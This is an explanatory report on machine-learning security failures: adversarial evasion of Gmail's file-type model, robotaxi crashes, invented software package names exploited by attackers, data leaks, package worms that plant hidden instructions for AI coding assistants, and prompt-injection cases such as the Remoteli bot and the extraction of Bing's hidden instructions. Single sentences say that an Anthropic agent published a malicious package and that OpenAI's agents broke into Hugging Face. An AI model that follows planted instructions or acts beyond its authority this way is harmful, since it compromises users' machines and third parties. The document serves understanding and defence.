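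If 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, a normal model that is 95 per cent accurate on ordinary inputs and misses every attack makes 495 errors on the ordinary inputs and 100 on the attacks, or 595 in total. A robust model does better only if its accuracy across all 10,000 inputs is above 94.05 per cent. At 94 per cent, one percentage point below the normal model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, it would make 600 errors and be the worse choice.

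If each successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the accuracy at which the robust model breaks even changes to about 86 per cent. Raff and colleagues accept that the difference in cost can be much larger, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that will not help to recover it. But they think most companies have cheaper remedies, such as requiring a credit card before granting access, adding rules written by people, or retraining the model every few months so that old attacks stop working.

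Malware authors also have easier options than studying the detector, such as disguising a file with widely available "packing" tools. In a discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part of a criminal's work was engineering a tool that could produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious common trace, not computing an adversarial example. Since many simpler attacks already got past detectors, he asked why his company should give priority to adversarial examples.

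Raff and colleagues make an exception for companies whose data or models have been stolen, and for products that attackers can take apart on their own computers. They put Cylance in the second group and consider robust methods one of its few workable defences.

The weak point in this argument is *p*, the share of inputs that are attacks, which the researchers estimated largely by judgement. If nobody notices computed attacks, the estimate will be too low. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that real attackers might compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it yet, and called for forensic methods to detect it. They thought that at present only the attacker could know for certain whether a blurred logo came from a calculation or a guess.

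The design of their study strengthens this objection. They looked only at pages about which the detector was uncertain, so they would have missed any computed change that made it confidently accept a page. They also chose the 100 pages by eye, although computed changes can be too small for a person to see. Their study is good evidence that phishers use simple tricks and that these often work, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses computed changes.

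Companies could reduce the uncertainty by having people check a random sample of all the detector's decisions, including the confident ones, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If a company checked 300 random inputs and found no attacks, it could be about 95 per cent confident that attacks made up less than 1 per cent of all inputs. But this works only if the checkers can recognise an attack.

Reports from users have a similar gap. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, studied phishing messages that recipients at five companies reported over ten months. All had passed every layer of the companies' defences, and many such campaigns use cloaking, which hides a malicious page from automated scanners. The collection would not have included a message that fooled both the filter and its reader.

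### Gmail's file router

In some products, a computed attack may be the easy option. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case in Gmail. Running every specialised malware scanner on every attachment is too expensive, so Gmail first checks for known signatures and then identifies the file type to choose a scanner. A PDF goes to a scanner for PDFs, and a Windows program to a different one. One of the tools that identified file types was Magika, a neural network that Google had also released to the public.

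The released model had the same parameters as the one in Gmail, so anyone could compute its gradients. The researchers, most of them at Google, searched for bytes they could change without breaking the file. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify malicious files in 90 per cent of cases. The file would then go to a scanner that was not built to detect it, so the attacker would not have to fool the right one. The 90 per cent applies only to Magika, but the team also built a proof of concept showing that malware could get through the whole Gmail system. They had Gmail's permission and sent the files only to themselves.

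Google has since deployed a defence that the team developed. Against the defended model, an attacker with considerable resources needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 per cent of the time. That is a large improvement, but Nasr and colleagues point out that a malware author can change thousands of bytes as long as the file still works, because it doesn't have to convince a human. They aimed to make the attack difficult enough that Magika would no longer be the weakest part of the system.

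Detectors that watch a company's network for intruders are harder to study from outside. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on them are impractical because an outsider normally can't obtain or query the model, and because the features depend on one another, so the attacker can't change them freely. The paper considers simple changes made blindly a more realistic threat. However, its argument depends on the model staying out of reach, which would be hard for a vendor to guarantee if it sold the same detector to thousands of customers.

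## Failures with no attacker, and how they become openings for one

Everyday use produces the kind of misjudged inputs that criminals have to look for when they want to evade a detector. Conditions may differ from those in the training data, developers may not have tested a situation that comes up in use, or the model may produce false statements that sound as confident as its true ones. People have died, been injured and lost money because of such failures, with no attacker involved. But an attacker who learns of such a weakness may be able to exploit it.

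### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving Volvo operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, which left ample time to brake.

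The software's classification of Herzberg switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, but was never pedestrian. The NTSB found that the software's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software predicted an object's path from the object's type and earlier positions. Whenever the type changed, it discarded the earlier positions, which were evidence that Herzberg was moving into the car's path.

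The software detected that a crash was imminent only 1.2 seconds beforehand. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action because a false alarm could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight.

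The case is only loosely an example of distributional shift. The NTSB's findings concern the system's design more than its training data, and people everywhere cross roads away from crosswalks. A better classifier might have saved Herzberg, but so might a rule that slowed the car for any moving object it could not identify, though such a rule would cause more needless braking. Uber later removed the delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

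### A robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over after a crash is often sensible, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had mistaken it for a side impact. Cruise recalled 950 cars that November to change how they responded to collisions. The recall notice described the danger of pulling over when someone was lying on the ground in the car's path. A test with a dummy under a stopped car would probably have exposed the fault, so the failure is a good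 example of incomplete testing, although Cruise has not published a full list of the tests it ran before the crash.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct. Cruise's staff did not mention it in those meetings. They were relying on a video of the crash to show it, but poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it only the part up to the first stop, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise's written report to the federal road-safety regulator also left out the dragging.

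Leaving out the last 20 feet made the case look like only a crash that a human driver had caused and a robotaxi could hardly have avoided, when it also involved a fault in software that hundreds of other cars were running. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

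### Who answers for a chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused to pay.

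British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

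Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave false information, and that a customer reasonably relied on that information and lost money. Air Canada argued that the correct policy was one click away, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

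The decision does not bind other courts. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a language model, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. A simple program with an outdated answer could have made the same mistake. The legal reasoning applies to either kind of chatbot and gives a company a reason to check what its chatbot tells people. But that reason may be weak, because most customers who lose a few hundred dollars will not bring a case.

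### Stop signs, wind and attackers

Engineers with a limited budget have to decide how much to spend on preventing attacks and how much on preventing accidents. In 2018, researchers who wanted to defend image classifiers often gave the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that this attacker has easier options. An altered sign takes expertise to make and may not fool the model in a real car. Anyone can put a bag over a sign or knock it down, which leaves the classifier nothing to recognise.

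Without any attacker, the wind blows signs down, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and some pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Even the best classifiers miss some ordinary signs. A self-driving car therefore needs to stay safe when it fails to see a stop sign, whatever the reason. Gilmer and colleagues doubted the value of a classifier that resisted tiny alterations but did worse on the signs that cars actually encounter. Raff and colleagues later quantified this trade-off.

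Gilmer and colleagues based their argument on the effort an attack takes, not on a count of fallen and altered signs. Siva Kumar and colleagues, who cited them in the 2019 catalogue of failures, called the wind "more realistic" than the attacker. That seems a safe guess about which happens more often. But an attacker can choose a dangerous junction and a busy hour, or alter many signs on the same day, and nobody can predict that from records of storm damage.

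The argument works best where one precaution covers both accidents and attacks. For example, a map that records where stop signs should be helps when wind, a vandal or a researcher has made a sign unusable. It helps less with things that should not be there. Evtimov and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers projected false stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings onto and around a road, making a car stop or veer out of its lane. A team that prepared only for common accidents might never test for such projections.

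Tests can also leave out accidents. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry of agent incidents with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for AI agents. Every one of those tests involves an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still do serious damage by accident, for example by deleting data.

Accidental errors can also help attackers find ways to exploit a system. Evtimov and colleagues saw this in deployed systems where one model acted on the output of another. If the first model let through an input it should have rejected, the next one received data it was not designed to handle. Harmless but unfamiliar inputs made the later parts of the system behave unpredictably. An attacker could learn how the system worked from that behaviour and use the information to design a harmful input.

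### Software packages that did not exist

Language models that write code sometimes name packages that do not exist, an error researchers call package hallucination. Packages are ready-made components that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. One command fetches a package by name, and installing it can run whatever code its author put there.

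When a model suggests a package that doesn't exist, the install command fails and the programmer has to look for the right one, which is only a nuisance. But anyone with an email address can upload to PyPI or npm, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. (An Anthropic agent published a malicious package on PyPI in 2026.) An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the nonexistent package names in its answers, and register one of them. The install command then runs the attacker's code, and no error message alerts the programmer to the mistake. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

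According to Willison (2024), Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, put 2,500 questions to several models and noticed that their answers repeatedly included instructions to install "huggingface-cli". The tool exists, but it installs under another name. Lanyado uploaded a harmless package called huggingface-cli and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. The Register reported that the Chinese company Alibaba had published installation instructions containing the wrong command, and the AI Incident Database preserves that report.

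The number of people who were misled is uncertain. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower count of more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and notes that their cause is unclear. Automated systems that copy or scan new packages add to such counts, and a person could also easily guess this name by mistake. Alibaba's instructions are better evidence of the danger than the download count, because they would have sent any reader who followed them to a stranger's package.

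### How often models invent packages

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, was the first large study of the problem. The researchers tested 16 models, 14 of them in both Python and JavaScript and two in Python only. Half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. A language model wrote the other half by turning descriptions of popular packages into programming tasks. Each of the 30 tests produced 19,200 code samples, for a total of 576,000.

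The researchers then had to find out which packages each sample needed. They collected the installation commands in the answers, but only about 7 per cent of the output contained any, so they also asked each model which packages its code required and which it would use for the original task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registry's list of 10 January 2024.

The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 440,445 of these cases, or 19.7 per cent, the package did not exist. The invented packages had 205,474 different names. The commercial models invented 5.2 per cent of the packages they named, and the open-source models 21.7 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 per cent. These are shares of all the packages that models named, many of them in reply to a direct question, so they don't mean that one in five installation commands would have failed.

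An attacker needs invented package names that the models repeat. The researchers took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43 per cent of cases and never in 39 per cent. Only 13.4 per cent of the invented Python package names were within two characters of a real one, so an attacker working from a list of likely typing errors would miss most of them and would have to question the models, as the researchers did.

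Newer models invent packages less often, but they still do it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same kinds of questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they named did not exist. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones. Churilov worked alone and the paper is a preprint, but he checked each name twice against the live registries. The checks lowered his earlier estimates by about a fifth, partly because he had counted some correct code as wrong.

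Smaller models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented an average of 24.7 per cent of the Python packages they named. Retrieval, which looks up relevant information and adds it to the question, reduced the rate to 11.5 per cent.

A rare error can still give an attacker many opportunities. Suppose a model gives the same false package name in 1 of every 1,000 answers. Over a million requests, that makes 1,000 chances for someone to install the attacker's package. If one user in 20 runs the install command without checking, the attacker gets 50 installations.

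How long the package stays online also matters. If the million requests arrive evenly over 100 days, there are ten chances a day. A registry that removes the package after three days cuts the total to 30 chances, which yield one or two installations. If the users are agents that run every command they write, all 30 result in installations.

One in 1,000 is probably too high for most names. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, and they came up about 26 times each in nearly 200,000 answers, or roughly once in 7,700. At that rate, a million requests would produce a given name about 130 times. An attacker could improve the odds by choosing a name that models give for a popular task. A name that several models share also reaches the customers of several companies. The attack is cheap, since registration is free and Churilov's whole set of questions cost about $1,160.

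### Malware under invented names

Criminals have used such names, although it is harder to show that an AI model led anyone to them. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, 25 had an owner about six months later. One had carried malware, which npm had removed. He did not inspect the contents of 22 others, and some owners may have been researchers or defenders who wanted to keep attackers from using a name. The models also recommended at least 23 other names that had belonged to malicious packages, even though the registries had removed the malware.

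Churilov also accidentally made public his list of the names that all five models had invented. It was available from 30 April 2026, one day after he reported the names privately to PyPI's security team and the company Socket. By November, strangers had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1 per cent each. He found no sign that publication helped attackers, but with so few names he could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1 per cent to about 10.5 per cent.

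The largest reported campaign is PhantomRaven, which the security company Koi uncovered in 2025. According to Particle News, its operators registered plausible names that code assistants sometimes suggest, and their packages had more than 86,000 downloads. The packages appeared to have no dependencies, but during installation they fetched more code from the attackers and stole passwords and access keys. If Koi is right about the names, this was deliberate slopsquatting. The download count does not measure how many victims followed a model's advice, because some packages imitated well-known tools.

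Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* (2026) gives another example, a malicious npm package called unused-imports, which models suggest in place of the genuine eslint-plugin-unused-imports. It still had about 233 downloads a week in early 2026, after npm had put it under a security hold, which normally replaces a package with a harmless placeholder. Some of these downloads may have come from people who shortened the long name themselves, not from AI suggestions. By late 2026 there was good evidence of malware under names that models invent, but these reports did not trace a particular victim's loss to a model's answer.

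Agents could make such losses more likely, because they can install a package before anyone has read its name. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found references to a nonexistent npm package called react-codeshift. A model had apparently combined the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name first appeared in a batch of 47 AI-written instruction files for agents. According to Xygeni, it had spread to 237 code repositories, and agents were still trying to install the package every day. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could.

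Checking that a package exists doesn't protect programmers once an attacker has registered the invented name. Spracklen and colleagues thought checking against a list of known good packages would work better, though someone has to maintain the list and programmers can't use new packages until they are added. They also retrained two models on answers without invented names. One, a DeepSeek model, saw its rate of invented names fall from 16.1 to 2.7 per cent, but its score on a standard programming test also fell, from 51.4 to 25.3 per cent.

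Some of the same researchers later tried to make models unlearn invented names, using the registry to tell which names were real. They acknowledged, as Churilov also notes, that an attacker who registers an invented name first can make the training treat it as real. It is therefore safer to assume that a bad package will sometimes get through, and to install new packages on an isolated machine without passwords or access keys, where an attacker's code may still run but can steal much less.

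## Data leaks and compromised software around AI models

An attacker who gets a malicious package onto a programmer's computer usually wants the passwords and access keys stored there. He can steal them without touching a machine learning model, and the same is true of many incidents classified as AI security. MITRE's *Case Studies Page* lists a leak at the company Clearview AI among attacks on machine learning, although MITRE noted that it involved no adversarial machine learning techniques. A 2026 roundup of AI-related security incidents by SC Media and the OWASP Generative AI Security Project prominently featured two worms, self-copying programs that spread through ordinary software packages.

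### Where the data and credentials sit

Suppose an insurance company builds an assistant to answer customers' questions about their claims. The company copies several years of letters into cloud storage and trains a model on them. Its programmers keep their code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. Some of the code contains access keys, which programs use in place of passwords to reach the cloud storage. Training produces a model file, which the company copies to its servers. A database stores logs of customers' conversations with the assistant. The system also depends on hundreds of software packages that strangers maintain.

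The letters and chat logs contain customers' private information, and the model file could be valuable to a competitor. But a thief may gain most from the repository, because it contains the keys to the other stores. A malicious package on a programmer's computer can steal the same keys.

### Six leaks from 2020 to 2025

Clearview AI sells face recognition to police forces. In 2020 it claimed to have three billion images, collected from public social media profiles. That April, TechCrunch reported that the company's code repository had a password but let anyone register as a new user. According to IPS News' *Security lapse exposed Clearview AI source code*, a reprint of the report, Mossab Hussein of the security company SpiderSilk found source code, keys to cloud storage and tokens that could have given access to the company's internal messages. The cloud storage held some 70,000 videos of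 residents entering and leaving a Manhattan apartment building, filmed by a camera in the lobby.

Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, said the flaw had exposed no personally identifiable information or biometric identifiers. That seems to conflict with the exposure of videos filmed at face height, though he may have meant the company's main database. He also said that an audit had found no other unauthorised access and that Clearview had changed the keys. TechCrunch said only that the files were open "for a time".

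MITRE warned that someone with access to the training data could have made the deployed model misclassify people. The evidence for this is weak, because Ton-That described the videos as raw footage for debugging a prototype camera, and an attacker would have had to change the training data, not just read it.

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source library that fetched user information from a cache, a fast temporary store. The server sent requests over shared connections and received the replies in order. If it cancelled a request after sending it but before receiving the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it. This usually caused an error, but if the leftover reply was of the expected type, the server accepted it, even when it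 contained another user's data.

At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI had made a change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. The bug may have exposed payment information for 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers who were active over the next nine hours. Another user could have seen a subscriber's name, addresses and the last four digits of a card number, but not the full number. OpenAI believed that very few subscribers' details had been seen, because another user had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page to see them. It added checks that cached data belonged to the user requesting it. Any online shop that used the library in the same way could have had this bug.

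That spring, Korean media reported that employees in Samsung's semiconductor division had pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and that one had submitted a meeting transcript to get minutes. The reports described three cases within about 20 days of the division allowing staff to use the chatbot. The leak did not involve a bug, but at the time OpenAI could train its models on such conversations unless the user opted out. There is no public evidence that ChatGPT repeated Samsung's code to an outsider, but Samsung had no reliable way to retrieve it, so the exposure has no clear end date. In May the company banned generative AI tools on its devices.

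In June 2023, the cloud-security company Wiz found a much longer exposure at Microsoft. Microsoft's AI researchers had published a link for downloading image-recognition models, but it gave access to their entire 38-terabyte storage account, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link had been public since July 2020, and after a renewal it was due to expire in 2051. Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it, and said that no customer data had been exposed.

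In January 2025, as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's chatbot was becoming famous, Wiz also found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could query without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and access keys. The logs went back to 6 January, and DeepSeek closed the database before Wiz published its findings on 29 January. This suggests the database was exposed for about three weeks at most, but Wiz did not establish when outsiders could first reach it.

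In the summer of 2025, Fast Company found about 4,500 ChatGPT conversations through Google, some of them about mental health and other intimate subjects. Users had shared these chats by link and ticked an option that made them discoverable in searches, which some seem to have done without understanding what it did. OpenAI called the option a short-lived experiment and withdrew it on 31 July. Three weeks later, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, whose share button published a web page without warning the user. Search engines can drop such pages from their results, but they can't delete copies that other people have saved.

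| Leak | Known viewers | A precaution that would probably have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI, 2020 | A security researcher | Closing registration to outsiders |
| ChatGPT bug, 2023 | Other ChatGPT users | Checking whose data the cache returned |
| Samsung, 2023 | OpenAI, which received the text | An approved service and rules on what staff may paste |
| Microsoft, 2020–2023 | Wiz's researchers | A read-only link to one folder, with an early expiry date |
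| DeepSeek, 2025 | Wiz's researchers | A password on the database |
| Shared chats, 2025 | Anyone who found them by searching | Keeping shared pages out of search engines |

The only people known to have accessed the data exposed at Clearview, Microsoft and DeepSeek were researchers who reported the exposures. This is weak evidence that nobody else did, because a company that leaves a data store open by mistake may not keep good records of who has read it.

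Most of the precautions in the table are ordinary security practice. MITRE drew the same lesson from Clearview's case and recommended least privilege, multi-factor authentication and monitoring as the foundation for defending any machine learning system. The lesson fits Samsung and the shared chats less well, because people typed private information into a chat box and misjudged where it would go, without anyone getting past an access control.

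Chat logs are also harder to protect than most business records. An online shop knows which database column holds card numbers and can encrypt or delete it. A chat log may contain a diagnosis, a password or a trade secret anywhere in the text, and the company running the chatbot can't be sure of finding them all. Deleting logs sooner can limit the damage from a leak, but it leaves the company with less evidence for investigating misuse or faults.

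### Compromised packages and model files

PyTorch is a free software library that many researchers use to build neural networks. Between 25 and 30 December 2022, Linux users who installed its nightly build, a test version released daily, could receive malware. The build needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's maintainers kept on their own server. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public registry, and the installer gave the PyPI version priority. The malicious package collected files from the user's home directory, including private keys, and sent them to an outside server.

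The maintainers told users to uninstall the build, renamed the package and reserved the old name on PyPI. The stable version of PyTorch was safe. Checking the package name would not have helped users because it was correct, whereas a programmer can discover that a name invented by a language model is wrong.

A model file can also carry malware. A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, but many programs save it using pickle, Python's traditional format for saved objects, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object along with its contents. Loading the file runs those instructions, which can include commands unrelated to the model. The model may still work normally afterward, giving the user no reason to suspect anything. Python's documentation warns people not to load pickle files they don't trust.

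Attackers have uploaded models containing harmful code to Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models there that could run harmful code when loaded. One opened a connection that would have given an outsider control of the user's computer. JFrog thought researchers might have uploaded some of the models to test the site's defences, and it did not identify a victim. A year later, another security company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that the site's scanner had not flagged. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face itself.

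A safer format, safetensors, stores only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so the file contains no code to run. The rest of the download can still be dangerous, because some models come with separate Python code that the user must run. The format also can't show whether someone has trained the model to misbehave.

The Microsoft link of 2023 involved both problems. Visitors could read, change and delete files, and Wiz pointed out that an attacker could have inserted malicious code into the models stored there. Anyone who followed Microsoft's instructions to download a model might then have run that code. The same mistake with a collection of photographs would have put the photographs at risk, but probably not the computers of the people who downloaded them.

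### The package worms of 2026

A worm called Shai-Hulud appeared on the npm registry in September 2025. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes how it stole a programmer's publishing token, found every package the token could update, added itself to them and published new versions. Anyone who installed one of these versions could then spread the worm further.

On 11 May 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP released a new malware variant, Mini Shai-Hulud, through TanStack, a family of packages for building websites. The group got in without a stolen password by exploiting a mistake in the settings of TanStack's automated build system. It left code there, which the project's normal release process ran about eight hours later. According to VentureBeat, 84 malicious versions of 42 packages appeared in six minutes. Within 48 hours the campaign had reached 172 packages, including some linked to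 the AI company Mistral.

VentureBeat also cited a figure from the company OX Security of 518 million cumulative downloads for the affected packages. This figure shows how popular the packages were, not how many computers were infected.

OpenAI was one victim. The company said in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware had infected two employees' devices and stolen a limited number of credentials from code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates that prove an application comes from OpenAI. The company found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates or reached customer data, but it replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their applications by 12 June.

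OpenAI had already started rolling out a setting that stops computers from installing very new package versions, and said it would have protected the two devices if they had received it. The delay gives other people time to discover malware, though it helps little if nobody inspects the package in the meantime. It can also hold up an urgent security fix.

The monitoring company Grafana Labs was another victim and received a ransom demand. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the intrusion was limited to the company's GitHub environment, with no unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

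The worm's source code appeared on GitHub the day after the TanStack attack, which made it easier for others to produce variants. One variant, Miasma, struck on 1 June, and Microsoft (2026) found it in more than 90 versions of 32 packages from the software company Red Hat. The SANS Internet Storm Center said that the packages together had about 80,000 downloads a week and that the attacker had used an employee's GitHub account to add steps to Red Hat's build process.

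The malicious packages therefore carried genuine provenance signatures, which record where and how a package was built. The signatures were accurate, since Red Hat's system had built the packages, but they could not show that the code was harmless. Red Hat said in *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) that its customers did not need to do anything. It had released no new version of the affected web console while the malware was in circulation, and its publication process strips out installation scripts. Microsoft recommended that anyone who might have installed the packages directly replace all credentials that could have leaked.

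A few days later Miasma turned up in Microsoft's code. The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (2026) says GitHub disabled the repositories, while 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* says Microsoft, which owns GitHub, shut them down. Attackers had already compromised one of the projects, durabletask, in May. The security researcher Paul McCarty suspected that they still had some of the credentials they stole then. If he was right, replacing every credential after the first attack might have prevented the second.

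Miasma could run when a programmer opened an infected project in an AI coding assistant such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Cursor, because these assistants read configuration files from the project's folder. In Claude Code, a team can list commands that run automatically at the start of a session, for example to install the packages everyone needs. An attacker who can add a file to the project can add their own command. The software around the model runs it, so the attacker doesn't have to deceive the model, which may never see the command.

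Like a pickle file, a project folder can therefore look like something to read but contain a program that runs when it is opened. AI assistants did not introduce this risk, and Miasma also used the automatic tasks in VS Code, an ordinary code editor. But programmers often ask an assistant to explain a project they have just downloaded, when they know least about what is in it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* describes an earlier worm, from a February 2026 campaign, that tampered with assistants' settings. It added hidden instructions telling the assistant to collect keys, so this part of the attack did depend on the model following them.

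The configuration files also make cleanup harder. Akamai found that Mini Shai-Hulud's changes to Claude Code and VS Code remained after the user uninstalled the infected package. Revoking a stolen token is normally the first step, but this malware checked whether the token still worked and deleted the victim's home directory if it didn't, so it was safer to isolate the machine before revoking the token.

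On 8 July npm stopped running packages' installation scripts by default, which blocked the method that Miasma had used in Red Hat's packages. Yassin and Rapoport (2026) reported in *Shai-Hulud's New Frontier* that a new campaign less than a month later relied instead on the settings of editors and AI agents. They work for the security vendor Backslash and present the campaign as evidence that npm's change was not enough. npm's change can't fully explain the new method, though, because Miasma was already using those settings in June.

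Scanning has not stopped compromised packages either. In *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, Woollacott (2026) reported in September that Aikido had found a Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases, all of which had passed the registry's malware scanning. Researchers had already documented the payload, which reappeared after 111 days.

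## Chatbots and assistants that followed instructions from strangers

The worm that planted instructions for coding assistants in February 2026 relied on a weakness common to all language models. A company instructs its chatbot in ordinary language, for example to answer questions about its cars. Customers' questions and any web pages or emails the chatbot reads are also in ordinary language. The software joins all of this into one text, and the model replies to the whole. If a stranger's part contains an instruction, the model may follow it.

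Websites have had a similar problem with databases, which take commands in a language called SQL. A careless programmer might build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a search box. A visitor could then type some SQL and make the database run it, an attack called SQL injection. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

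Language models have no equivalent remedy, as David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text before it. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a sentence in her CV telling the model to approve her. The model receives both the recruiter's request and the applicant's sentence as tokens. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to prioritize the recruiter's request, but the model can still mistake the applicant's sentence for an instruction it should follow.

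The harm from a mistake depends on what the system can do. A mistake may not matter much if the system only shows an answer to the person typing, but it can harm someone else if the system can also read private files, send messages or spend money.

### From a tweeting bot to a car dealer's chatbot

The remote jobs website Remoteli.io had a Twitter bot that used OpenAI's GPT-3 model to say positive things about remote work. On 15 September 2022, Twitter users found that they could tell the bot to ignore its instructions and say something else. One user got it to threaten to overthrow the president, according to Willison, who had named the technique prompt injection a few days earlier. The Decoder reported that the bot also revealed its original instructions. Hundreds of people tried the technique before the bot shut down, according to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with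 newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022). The bot's public tweets embarrassed the company, but it apparently couldn't do anything except tweet.

In February 2023, the day after Microsoft announced its chatbot Bing Chat, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu got it to reveal its hidden instructions, which included its codename, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing that name. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) explains that the model processed the instructions and the conversation as one document, so Liu could ask for the text at the beginning. Another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same instructions by posing as an OpenAI developer, and Microsoft later confirmed that they were genuine.

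Liu's first method stopped working within two days, but he soon found another. The leak did little damage because the instructions contained nothing very sensitive, but it would have been more serious if they had included a password.

In December 2023, a software engineer asked the chatbot on a California Chevrolet dealer's website to write a computer program, and it did. After his screenshots spread, other people joined in, and one got the chatbot to agree to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) noted that the agreement was not legally binding. Fullpath, the company that supplied the chatbot, shut it down on that site. Fullpath's chief executive said that people had tried to mislead the chatbot for hours, that most attempts had failed and that it had disclosed no confidential data. Business Insider read some of the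 logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused.

The dealer's chatbot could agree to a sale, but there is no sign that it could complete one. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake because a customer had reasonably relied on it. A buyer who had told the dealer's chatbot what to answer would struggle to argue that they had reasonably relied on its reply.

In these three cases, people typed directly to a chatbot. Willison prefers to call it jailbreaking when users trick a model into an embarrassing answer, and reserves "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. He worries that developers who confuse the two will dismiss injection as a public-relations problem for the company that made the model. The danger is more serious when the model reads text that a stranger wrote and the user is the victim.

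### EchoLeak and the three conditions

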